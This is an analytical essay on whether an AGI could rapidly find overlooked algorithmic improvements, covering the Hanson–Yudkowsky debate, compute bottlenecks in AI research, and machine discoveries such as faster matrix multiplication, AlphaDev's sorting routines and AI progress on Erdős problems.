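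If every system before AGI learns from the same human writing, they may all overlook the same improvements, and an AGI of a different design could still find them. But if the AGI learns from that writing too, it will probably have the same blind spots. In 2022, Christiano wrote that AI systems learning to program were using styles and tools similar to people's and showed no sign of perceiving code in a new way. He expected further progress in this direction to bring important innovations in how to use large models, but he thought these innovations would cut the computing needed for an impressive result by a factor of two or perhaps ten, not a hundred.

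### Many small innovations

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, reaches a similar conclusion from how innovation usually works. He was arguing with Yudkowsky about this in the 1990s, and *Re: Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1998) quotes a message in which Hanson says that if AI progress came from half a dozen big insights, they would all fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at programming AI as the experts. In practice, people need years of reading and experience to get that good.

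Yudkowsky replied with new research by the biologist Allen Orr, which challenged the view that evolution proceeds by many tiny mutations. Orr found that the sizes of the mutations behind an adaptation fit an exponential distribution, with many small ones and a few large ones. If improvements to AI followed the same pattern, the largest 20 per cent would account for about 52 per cent of the total gain. Most innovations could then be small, as Hanson says, and a machine that found a few of the large ones would still make a big difference.

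Hanson and Yudkowsky had a longer debate in 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In it, Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools until it is ready to take over the world economy. He thinks the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Yet the tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

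Hanson doubts that a few missing insights held Engelbart back. He thinks a trip forward in time to see modern software would have made little difference, because a useful tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually build up among a large community of people who make and use it. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's case differed from AI in what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or structure. Engelbart's tools helped his team work but did not change their brains.

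In Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), the main question is how "chunky" and powerful the undiscovered insights about thinking are. He allows that some insights might only be useful to a brain with a different structure from ours, but he thinks powerful ones are rare. Older AI researchers told him that proposed new designs almost always rearrange old ones, and he credits most big successes in AI to cheaper hardware and combining many small contributions.

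Hanson also responds to the objection that people make many reasoning mistakes. He argues that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and resources, and that it isn't clear people's biases do them much harm in typical real decisions. He expects future minds to be more reliable because computing will be cheaper, not because of a new insight about how to think. If Hanson is right, part of an AGI's advantage in long chains of inference would come from cheaper hardware, and its predecessors would share that advantage to a lesser degree.

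In conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), Hanson compares intelligence to an economy of separate industries. Google's advances in software gave it a big lead in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy. Similarly, an insight that improved one mental skill would not make an AI better at everything. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists evidence he would like to see more of, including examples of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to performance.

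Hanson mainly argues against the idea that one small project could outgrow the rest of the world. An AGI could find many easy gains without outgrowing the world, for example if several laboratories built similar systems in the same month and all found the same gains. Small innovations also aren't necessarily hard to find. A thousand improvements of 1 per cent each would multiply to a factor of about 21,000, and a machine that could see them all in the code might make them in a few days. Hanson's better point is that such insights usually come from building and using things. If so, even a machine that was very good at reading code couldn't find most of them that way.

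### What the argument predicts

The hundred-improvement model must include earlier AI systems to show how the easy gains could be taken before an AGI arrives. After people have searched, 21 easy gains remain if the machine's order of difficulty is unrelated to theirs. Suppose three weaker systems come before the AGI, and each finds half of the remaining gains within its reach. The table shows how many each finds under three assumptions.

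| What the weaker systems can reach | First system | Second system | Third system | Left for the AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 gains | about 10 | about 5 | about 3 | about 3 |
| All but 5, which need a full AGI | 8 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| None, because the ability appears only with AGI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |

If the prior-depletion argument is right, the outcome should look like the top row. Machines should start finding small improvements to AI code years before AGI, and find fewer as successive systems search the same code. AGI should then bring no special burst of easy gains. On the threshold view, shown in the bottom row, machines would find few improvements until AGI and then a great many at once.

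Counting machine-found improvements could be misleading. Developers keep writing new code, so the total could rise every year even if each program quickly ran out of easy gains. A better test would have successive AI systems try to improve the same training program, each with the same amount of computing power. If a later system halved the computing power needed for training after several earlier ones had found almost nothing left to improve, that would be strong evidence against the argument that the easy gains would already be taken.

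It is less certain that the gains will come years before AGI than that they will come before it at all. A system that can see flaws in code might appear five years before AGI or only five months before. Developers need time to test each change and build it into the next model, so if the gap is short, many of the easy gains could still be there when AGI arrives, even though a weaker system could have found them.

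## The case that experiments and computing power, not ideas, are the limit

Even if many easy improvements remained and an AGI had promising ideas that no person had thought of, it could still improve slowly, because it would need to test those ideas. Most ideas about learning algorithms look plausible until somebody tries them. Developers test an idea by training one network with the change and another without it, then comparing the two, which can take a great deal of computing power.

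### Cheap tests and costly ones

Some ideas take very little time and computing power to test. Suppose an AGI proposes a faster sorting routine. An automatic evaluator (a program that scores a proposed solution without human judgement) can time the routine on a few thousand lists and check that each comes out in order. If each test takes a second, one computer can test 86,400 routines in a day. It doesn't matter if nearly all of them are bad, because the evaluator will reject those.

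Developers can't test a new network architecture this way, because they need to know how capable the network is after training. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. If each idea had to be tested in a three-month run before the next could build on it, a laboratory could test only four successive ideas a year, however fast its researchers thought.

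Even a finished training run may not show whether a change to the algorithm was an improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe an "evaluation problem", which is that nobody has a fast way to measure general intelligence that still works above the human level. Two sorting routines can be compared by their speed, but two large models may each be better at different things.

Laboratories can save computing power by testing ideas on small models first. But a trick that helps a small network may do nothing for a large one, and an idea that looks poor at small scale may prove valuable at a larger one. Even the transformer has only a small advantage in small training runs. Researchers can partly correct for this with scaling laws, formulas that use the results of a series of small runs to predict how a bigger one will perform. Chan and colleagues note that such predictions already work from very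 small runs, but they think it is unclear how much researchers can learn from small experiments as the largest models keep growing.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a trained model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing architectures. They also explain why AI's help with easily checked work might produce only a short burst of progress. Suppose two parts of the training process each account for half its cost, and AI can improve only one. Making that part ten times cheaper cuts the total cost to 55 per cent of the original, and making it free cuts the total only to 50 per cent.

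Some parts of an AI system can also be improved only so far. Kernels, the routines that carry out a network's arithmetic on a chip, can at most double in speed if they already run at half the chip's capacity. An AGI could therefore find hundreds of improvements to kernels and gain less than from one training method that needed a third of the computing power.

### What a fixed budget buys

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes a laboratory with enough computing power for one experiment at the size of its largest model. It could instead run 1,000 experiments at a thousandth of that size. The table compares these with experiments that each need a tenth of the computing power of a full-size run, assuming for now that every experiment gives the right answer.

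| Cost of each test | Ideas tested | Improvements found if 1 idea in 100 works | Improvements found if 1 idea in 20 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 of a full-size run | 1,000 | 10 | 50 |
| 1/10 of a full-size run | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If one in 100 of people's ideas works and each test uses a tenth of the computing power of a full-size run, a laboratory finds one improvement for every ten full-size runs' worth of computing power. If an AGI then offers 100,000 more ideas that are no better on average than people's, the laboratory finds no more improvements than before, because it lacks the computing power to test the extra ideas. The AGI helps only if a larger share of its ideas work. Even a perfect judge of ideas could raise the number of improvements per test at most a hundredfold, and only fivefold if one in five of people's ideas already worked.

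Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a laboratory spends one budget on testing 1,000 ideas at small scale, and 10 of the ideas are good. If the small tests pass nine in ten of the good ideas and one in ten of the bad, 9 good ideas and 99 bad ones remain. With a second budget, the laboratory can test ten of these 108 at the larger scale, and it will find 0.8 improvements on average. If the small tests passed only one in a hundred of the bad ideas, about half of the remaining ideas would be good, and the same ten larger tests would find nearly five improvements. Predicting large-scale results more accurately from small tests would therefore make the laboratory almost six times as productive, with the same ideas and computing power.

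Developers use their computing power as if experiments matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for final training runs. The other 90 per cent went into experiments, which here means training that didn't directly produce a public model.

### How well thinking can replace computing power

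The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. In AI research, the inputs are thinking and computing power. If σ is zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, so extra thinking without extra computing power achieves nothing. If σ is above 1, a laboratory can make up for a shortage of computing power by thinking more, for example by designing its experiments more carefully.

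Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula for the research effort *F* that comes from an amount of computing power *K* and an amount of thinking *L*:

```
F = (γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ),   where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ
```

Here γ is the weight on computing power. The table shows how research effort changes if computing power stays fixed and both inputs start at 1 with equal weights.

| σ | Effort with 100 times as much thinking | Effort with unlimited thinking |
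|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | no limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the case where σ is about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress in AI software only about 30-fold. A laboratory that reached that limit would make two and a half years of progress in a month. If σ were 0.5, the same researchers would only double the pace. So we can conclude little from the existence of a bottleneck unless we know roughly how tight it is, and Forethought quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate.

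Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages during those years, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. This suggests that one can replace the other, and the resulting estimate of σ is 2.58.

But the largest models grew over the same period, so an experiment close to their size needed more computing power every year. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which the input is the number of such experiments a company can run. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them, as if they couldn't manage with fewer. The second estimate is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from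 zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more large experiments.

Both estimates come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They differ because of an assumption about whether a useful experiment needs a fixed amount of computing power or a fixed fraction of what the largest model needs. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, leans towards the fixed fraction, at least for the most important experiments, and notes that growth in computing power hasn't allowed companies to run more of those. Whitfill and Wu point out that if a fixed amount were right, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely.

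However, the second estimate relies on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They took that ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's figure for the same company and year implies nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs, although the two sources may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio would not change either estimate of σ, but if the ratio has changed a lot over the years, both estimates could be wrong, the second one badly.

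The first estimate isn't secure either. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe the results of their checks as similar, but only an estimate below 1 implies a ceiling. Altogether, the data are compatible with a tight bottleneck, a loose one or none.

Better algorithms might themselves make more experiments possible. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that past improvements made experiments more efficient as well as training runs. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train today's best model, a laboratory can run twice as many tests at that level. But if it uses the saving to train a better model, it needs to know which ideas work at the new level, and it can run no more tests there than it previously could at the old one. Whitfill and Wu's second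 version assumes that useful experiments must keep up with the best model in this way, so algorithmic progress never increases their number.

### Whether AI progress can yet sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating σ by asking how much improvements in AI speed up AI research once all the bottlenecks are taken into account. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems could keep speeding up AI progress without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

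Their calculation multiplies three quantities, two of which they can estimate roughly. Training efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so a 1 per cent increase in effort seems to produce about a 1 per cent increase in efficiency. A 1 per cent increase in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of capability, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The third quantity is how much each extra point raises research effort. For progress to sustain itself, that would have to be about 15 per cent.

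The third quantity is how much each point adds, and the evidence for that is poor. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. At 15 per cent per point, the gain would have been about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is itself very likely too high, so they conclude that progress was not self-sustaining over this period. They also think the effect of each point has been growing, and don't rule out that progress will become self-sustaining soon.

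An AGI could still find a batch of easy gains below this threshold, but its progress would then slow down because each round of improvements would lead to a smaller one. The 9 per cent also covers every way in which AI helps researchers, including plain speed, so it doesn't isolate the effect of thinking differently. But repeating the calculation for later models could test whether experiments are the bottleneck. If they are, the gain per point should eventually fall as AI systems improve, because the extra thinking will have to wait for computing power. So far it seems to be rising. In research notes for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the economists say they don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck, including experiments, overwhelming.

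### Getting more from each experiment

A mind that reasons further ahead might need fewer experiments. It could choose more promising ideas, learn more from each run, catch mistakes before a run starts, or replace some runs with theory. Genewein and colleagues say that better hypotheses and fewer experiments could help offset the rising cost of research.

Whitfill and Wu's second version includes a term for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. They show that this term doesn't affect their result if it stays constant, as it would if AI systems were no better at extrapolating than people. But if an AGI could learn from a run one ten-thousandth of full size what people learn from a run one-thousandth of full size, it could do ten times as many useful experiments on the same hardware. We can't tell from either estimate of σ whether this is possible, because both describe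 companies whose researchers were human.

Some of this would come from the AGI's speed rather than from thinking differently. For example, it could spend the equivalent of a thousand hours on the results of a small run. But even a copy slowed to human pace might notice a pattern in the network's internal measurements that an equally skilled engineer would miss.

Catching bugs would help to a limited extent. If a bug ruins one run in five, a mind that caught every bug in advance would get 25 per cent more useful runs from the same computing power. A code modality should be good at this kind of work.

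In principle, theory could help much more. If a change makes a program do the same calculation in fewer steps, an AGI might prove that it works without training anything. The effect of a change to what the network learns is harder to predict. Scaling laws can help, but researchers need training runs to produce them, and no existing theory predicts from a design alone how capable a large network will become. An AGI that could follow very long chains of inference might discover such a theory, and many tests that now take a lot of computing power would then take little. But such a theory may not exist if Loosemore's argument about minds also holds for neural networks.

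There is some evidence that machines can choose experiments well. Chan and colleagues cite research in which language models were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which ideas would work. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of its models with human researchers on decisions about AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Anthropic was assessing its own model, and the comparison doesn't measure how many training runs the better decisions would save. The improvement could also come from greater general ability.

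The evidence on catching bugs is less encouraging. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people get 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. So far, models seem to do best where they can get a score quickly, which is also where experiments need the fewest resources.

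Nobody has directly measured how much computing power better thinking can save. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI systems taking over research, allows that a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress, but leaves this for future work. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* that the debate rests on unreliable data and that experiments are the best way to improve that data.

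Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Using AI agents in place of people would make this cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either alone did little but doubling both did a lot, that would suggest that a shortage of either one severely limits progress.

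These experiments would measure the value of more thinking. To measure the value of thinking differently, a company could give people and an AI system the same untested ideas, the same computing budget, and unlimited time to think. It could then count the improvements each found that also worked at full scale.

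## Algorithms that machines found and people had missed

Until somebody runs such a test, the best evidence of what a different kind of mind might find comes from machines that have already found things people missed. Examples go back to the 1980s and mostly involve mathematics and short pieces of software. None of the machines was an AGI, and most were not working on their own algorithms, but the examples give some idea of how large such discoveries are and how much searching they take.

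### Three early finds

In 1987 Massalin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, described a "superoptimizer", a program that looks for the shortest way to do a small calculation on a given processor. It tries every single instruction, then every sequence of two, then every sequence of three, and throws out nearly all of them by running them on a few test numbers. One target was the sign function, which gives −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 1 for a positive number. Programmers usually write it with tests and jumps. The superoptimizer found a version with four instructions and no jumps:

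1. Double the number. This pushes its sign into the carry bit, which normally records that an addition has overflowed.
2. Subtract the carry bit from zero, which gives −1 if the number was negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Subtract the doubled number and the carry bit from zero. This sets the carry bit again unless the original number was zero.
4. Double the answer from step 2 and add the carry bit.

A negative number gives −2 + 1 = −1, zero gives 0 + 0 = 0, and a positive number gives 0 + 1 = 1. The machine found this ingenious-looking trick by trying every possible sequence of instructions. With 50 instructions to choose from, there are about 6 million sequences of four instructions and 2 × 10²⁰ of twelve, so the method works only for very short programs.

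The Robbins problem is closer to the long chains of inference that Yudkowsky had in mind. In 1933 the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them state that order and grouping make no difference to "or". The third is:

```
not( not(x or y) or not(x or not y) ) = x
```

Several mathematicians, including the logician Alfred Tarski, tried and failed to settle the question. In October 1996 EQP, a program William McCune had written at Argonne National Laboratory, proved that the three equations are enough. It combined equations to derive new ones for about eight days until it reached a result that mathematicians already knew to be sufficient. The proof was short enough for people to check easily by hand, but nobody had found it in 63 years.

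Also in 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip that could tell a low tone from a high one. He began with random circuits, measured how well each separated the two tones, and bred from the best for thousands of generations. Engineers would normally use a clock to measure a frequency, but Thompson's circuit had none. It used fewer than 40 of the 100 available cells. A few of those cells had no wired connection to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he disabled them. They probably affected their neighbours through the power supply or stray electric fields.

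No designer would have thought of that, because designers treat the parts of a digital chip as perfect switches. But the circuit was nearly useless, because it depended on the quirks of one corner of one chip and worked reliably only near the temperature at which it had evolved.

### Why 4 by 4 matrices took 49 multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, so a better way to multiply them could improve an AI's own algorithms.

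To multiply two 2 by 2 matrices in the ordinary way, you work out four entries, each the sum of two products, which takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen managed with seven. If the matrices are *a* and *b*, and *a*12 means the entry in row 1 and column 2 of *a*, his seven products are:

```
p1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
p2 = (a21 + a22) b11
p3 = a11 (b12 - b22)
p4 = a22 (b21 - b11)
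p5 = (a11 + a12) b22
p6 = (a21 - a11)(b11 + b12)
p7 = (a12 - a22)(b21 + b22)
```

Adding and subtracting these gives the four entries of the answer:

```
c11 = p1 + p4 - p5 + p7
c12 = p3 + p5
c21 = p2 + p4
c22 = p1 - p2 + p3 + p6
```

For example, *p*3 + *p*5 is *a*11·*b*12 − *a*11·*b*22 + *a*11·*b*22 + *a*12·*b*22. The middle terms cancel and leave *a*11·*b*12 + *a*12·*b*22, which is the right answer.

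Strassen's formulas never swap the order of the factors in a product, so they still work if each entry is itself a matrix. A 4 by 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 by 2 matrix whose entries are 2 by 2 blocks. Multiplying two such matrices takes seven block multiplications, and each of those takes seven multiplications of numbers. The total is 49, compared with 64 for the standard method.

For more than fifty years, nobody found a general method for multiplying 4 by 4 matrices that used fewer than 49 multiplications and also worked when the entries were blocks instead of single numbers.

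### How machines got to 47 and 48

With AlphaTensor, announced in 2022, DeepMind turned the search into a single-player game. The game starts with a three-dimensional table of numbers that records which products a correct method has to add up. Each move represents one multiplication and subtracts a simple pattern from the table. The game ends when every number in the table is zero, and the moves then make up a correct method. DeepMind trained a neural network to play the game, much as it had trained AlphaZero to play chess and Go.

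AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but it works only in binary arithmetic, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, it didn't beat 49. It also found a method that multiplies a 4 by 5 matrix by a 5 by 5 matrix with 76 multiplications, where the previous best took 80.

In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary coding agent. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs, each of which encodes a possible solution. A language model repeatedly changes some of the better programs, and an automatic evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results so that the best can be kept.

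For the 4 by 4 problem, DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve a program that searched for multiplication methods. AlphaEvolve rewrote the program, and the evaluator scored each version by the fewest multiplications in any method it found. 56 years after Strassen's method, one version found a method that used 48 multiplications and worked for matrices of complex numbers, which can include the square root of −1. Using complex numbers was a drawback for most purposes, since multiplying two of them takes at least three ordinary multiplications. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) soon gave a method that didn't need them.

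### What one saved multiplication is worth

The table shows what each method saves when used recursively, on smaller and smaller blocks, to multiply two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices.

| Multiplications for a 4 by 4 matrix | Where the method works | Growth with matrix size *n* | Multiplications for 1,024 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (ordinary) | everywhere | *n*³ | 1,074 million |
| 49 (Strassen, 1969) | everywhere | *n*^2.807 | 282 million |
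| 48 (AlphaEvolve, 2025) | complex numbers, later any numbers that can be halved | *n*^2.792 | 255 million |
| 47 (AlphaTensor, 2022) | binary arithmetic | *n*^2.777 | 229 million |

A single use of the 48-multiplication method saves 1 multiplication in 49, or about 2 per cent. Repeated use on a matrix with 1,024 rows raises the saving to nearly 10 per cent. That would be worth a lot to a company that spends billions on computing, but multiplications are not the only operations that take time.

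In *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) also counted the additions, subtractions and scalings. The first program for the version without complex numbers needed 315 of these as well as its 48 multiplications. They found a version that needs only 204. Applied repeatedly down to single numbers, it takes about 7.4·*n*^2.792 operations, while a well-known variant of Strassen's method takes about 6·*n*^2.807. The new method's count grows more slowly but has a larger constant factor, so it needs fewer operations only when the matrices have more than about a million rows. With the original 315 operations, the matrices would need more than 10¹⁷ rows. Dumas and colleagues reduce the count further by first converting the matrices into a different form, so the new method needs fewer operations than the Strassen variant at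 smaller sizes.

However, programmers rarely repeat a method like this down to single numbers. They can use it once on large blocks and multiply the blocks in the ordinary way. The 48-multiplication method then needs one fewer block multiplication than two rounds of Strassen's method, but 48 more block additions. Multiplying two blocks with *m* rows takes about 2*m*³ operations and adding them takes *m*², so the new method uses fewer operations once *m* is above about 24, or the whole matrix has more than about 100 rows. But one use can't save more than about 2 per cent of the operations, and moving large blocks in and out of a chip's memory for the extra additions could easily take more time than that saves.

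A machine found a solution that mathematicians had failed to find for half a century, but it was an improvement of at most 2 per cent in a single use. The achievement is still real, since people had looked hard for a better method. It supports the first part of the claim about easy gains but not the last, because the improvement was small.

### The exponent

Mathematicians also study how the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows when *n* is extremely large. The number is roughly *n* raised to some power, and they want to know how low that power can go. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lists the records. Strassen's method gave 2.807 in 1969. The record had fallen to 2.3755 by 1990, and 35 more years of work lowered it only to 2.371339.

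In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the best known upper limit on the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.371177, in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. They are unusually clear about how much of the gain came from the machine. The best known approach searches for good values of many parameters, and any set of values that meets certain conditions proves an upper limit on the exponent. Earlier researchers had searched a version with about 25,000 parameters. Dupont and colleagues rewrote the search to run in parallel on modern chips, which let them handle about 7 million. Their own program lowered the limit by about 0.000097.

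They then gave that program to AlphaEvolve. Each version AlphaEvolve wrote ran for about five hours on one graphics processor and was scored by the exponent it reached. AlphaEvolve's changes lowered the exponent by another 0.000065, about 40 per cent of the total gain. Dupont and colleagues then checked the final result in exact arithmetic to rule out rounding errors.

For matrices with a million rows, the combined improvement would reduce the number of operations by about 0.2 per cent if nothing else changed. But Zadeh notes that you can't tell from the exponent alone how large a matrix must be before such a method becomes faster, and computer scientists generally regard methods of this kind as impractical for matrices of any size people use. Dupont and colleagues describe their gain as similar to most of those made in the last 40 years, and they expect larger gains to need new mathematical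 ideas. Two months later, Zadeh lowered the exponent by a further 0.000018 with a more conventional search over 212,820 parameters.

### How often AlphaEvolve succeeds

We can't learn much from records like these about how often a machine succeeds, because researchers rarely publish failures. DeepMind gave some idea in 2025, when it reported AlphaEvolve's results on more than 50 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known solution on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent.

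One of the improvements was to the kissing number problem, which asks for the largest number of equal spheres that can touch another sphere of the same size at once without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. Nobody knows the answer in 11 dimensions, but mathematicians had an arrangement of 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one of 593.

A success rate of one in five is high for problems that mathematicians had already worked on. But DeepMind chose the problems, and all of them had solutions that a program could score. People also do a good deal of work before the search begins, so an improvement can take a lot of human effort even when the search itself is easy. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), an account of how mathematicians use AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months finding out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions.

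### One instruction fewer

Sorting a list is one of the most common jobs a computer does, and programmers have worked on it since the 1950s. The standard library of the C++ programming language includes special routines for sorting very short lists, which longer sorts call repeatedly. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced AlphaDev, which searched for better versions of these routines.

AlphaDev built sorting programs out of individual processor instructions. Like AlphaTensor, it treated the task as a game. Each move added an instruction, and the score depended on whether the program sorted correctly and how short or fast it was. Three different numbers can come in only six orders, so a computer can quickly check a routine for sorting them in every case.

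The existing routine for sorting three numbers took 18 instructions, and AlphaDev found one with 17. The old routine found the smallest of the three numbers after it had already put two of them in order. Comparing the third number with the smaller of those two is enough, so AlphaDev left out an instruction that copied a value.

According to DeepMind, the new routines made sorting up to 70 per cent faster for short lists and about 1.7 per cent faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. The gain is smaller for long lists because a program sorting one spends most of its time dividing it into smaller pieces, and only calls the short routines at the end. The library's maintainers adopted the new code, which DeepMind described as the first change to that part of the library in over a decade.

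This is close to the kind of flaw a code modality should reveal, repeated work in a program that thousands of experts could have read. Fixing it saved very little in each use, and mattered only because computers run the routines so often.

### A faster radio receiver

Machines have found larger gains in newer fields. *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Telco Engineer, a system built at the chip company NVIDIA. In each round, a language model proposes several different ideas for an algorithm. Coding agents then write programs for the ideas in parallel, with several agents on each idea so that a good idea isn't rejected because of one bad program. The agents can run, but not edit, an evaluator that measures how well each program works and how complex it is, for example by timing it.

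The system lets the agents see the code of earlier programs but hides the scores. When agents could see the scores, they tended to make small changes to an existing program instead of trying the new idea.

Aït Aoudia and colleagues gave the system two tasks. One was to design an equaliser, the part of a receiver that undoes the distortion a radio signal picks up in transit. The signal used OTFS, a method engineers first proposed in 2017 for links with fast-moving receivers. The system produced equalisers that were more accurate than the best known ones and about 3.6 times as fast as the strongest of them.

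The other task was to decode a signal without pilots, the known symbols that a transmitter normally includes so that the receiver can measure the distortion. Only neural networks had done this before. The system found ordinary algorithms that worked about as well and that an engineer can read and explain.

A speed-up of 3.6 times is far larger than anything AlphaTensor or AlphaDev achieved, but the comparison is not quite fair. Engineers have studied OTFS equalisers a good deal, but for less than ten years, and nobody has tuned them as hard as the sorting routines on which every computer depends. The size of the speed-up also depends on how carefully the older equalisers were programmed. The tests were simulations, which can repeat the same transmission as often as necessary, yet Aït Aoudia and colleagues found that running the evaluator was usually the slowest part of the search and took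 most of the computing power.

### Old questions in pure mathematics

In 2026, machines made more discoveries in mathematics than in any other field. Most were theorems rather than algorithms, but they are relevant to whether a machine can easily find what experts have missed.

In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the question as simple to explain but mathematically deep. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Daniel Litt suggested that the model had been lucky to find a case where experts had tried and missed something, and guessed that such cases would be "not that rare".

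OpenAI followed this in August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results on long-standing problems, and claimed that nobody had made progress on the main ones for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. If a machine is the first to combine two recent papers, it has found something people missed, but people had only had a short time to find it.

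Announcements like these leave out the failures, the cost and any help from people. Adamczewski and Bloom tried to fix this with a controlled test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website of Erdős's problems, had criticised using the whole collection to measure AI, because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and their solutions were straightforward variations on known techniques. For the test, he chose the 68 open conjectures he considered hardest and most interesting, each of which would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person solved it.

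Each AI model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The models worked without human help or internet access. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures. Four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved 5 conjectures in all. One of them was probably the oldest open problem that Erdős posed. It dates from 1931, when he was 18, and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two groups have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does every longer list of doublings. The set 3, 5, 6, 7 does slightly better, because its largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős thought that the saving could never exceed some fixed factor,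 however long the list. In the best construction known before Astra's proof, the largest number was about 0.44 times that of the doublings. Astra proved that this ratio can be made as small as you like. Its proof uses linear algebra and doesn't show how long the list must be. The cheaper of its two successful attempts cost $405.

The attempts also show roughly how difficulty for the machine compares with difficulty for people. Astra solved two of the conjectures in ten attempts out of ten, and one of these took as little as $47 and five hours. Bloom had picked both as hard problems, and nobody had solved them before. But Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures without solving any of them.

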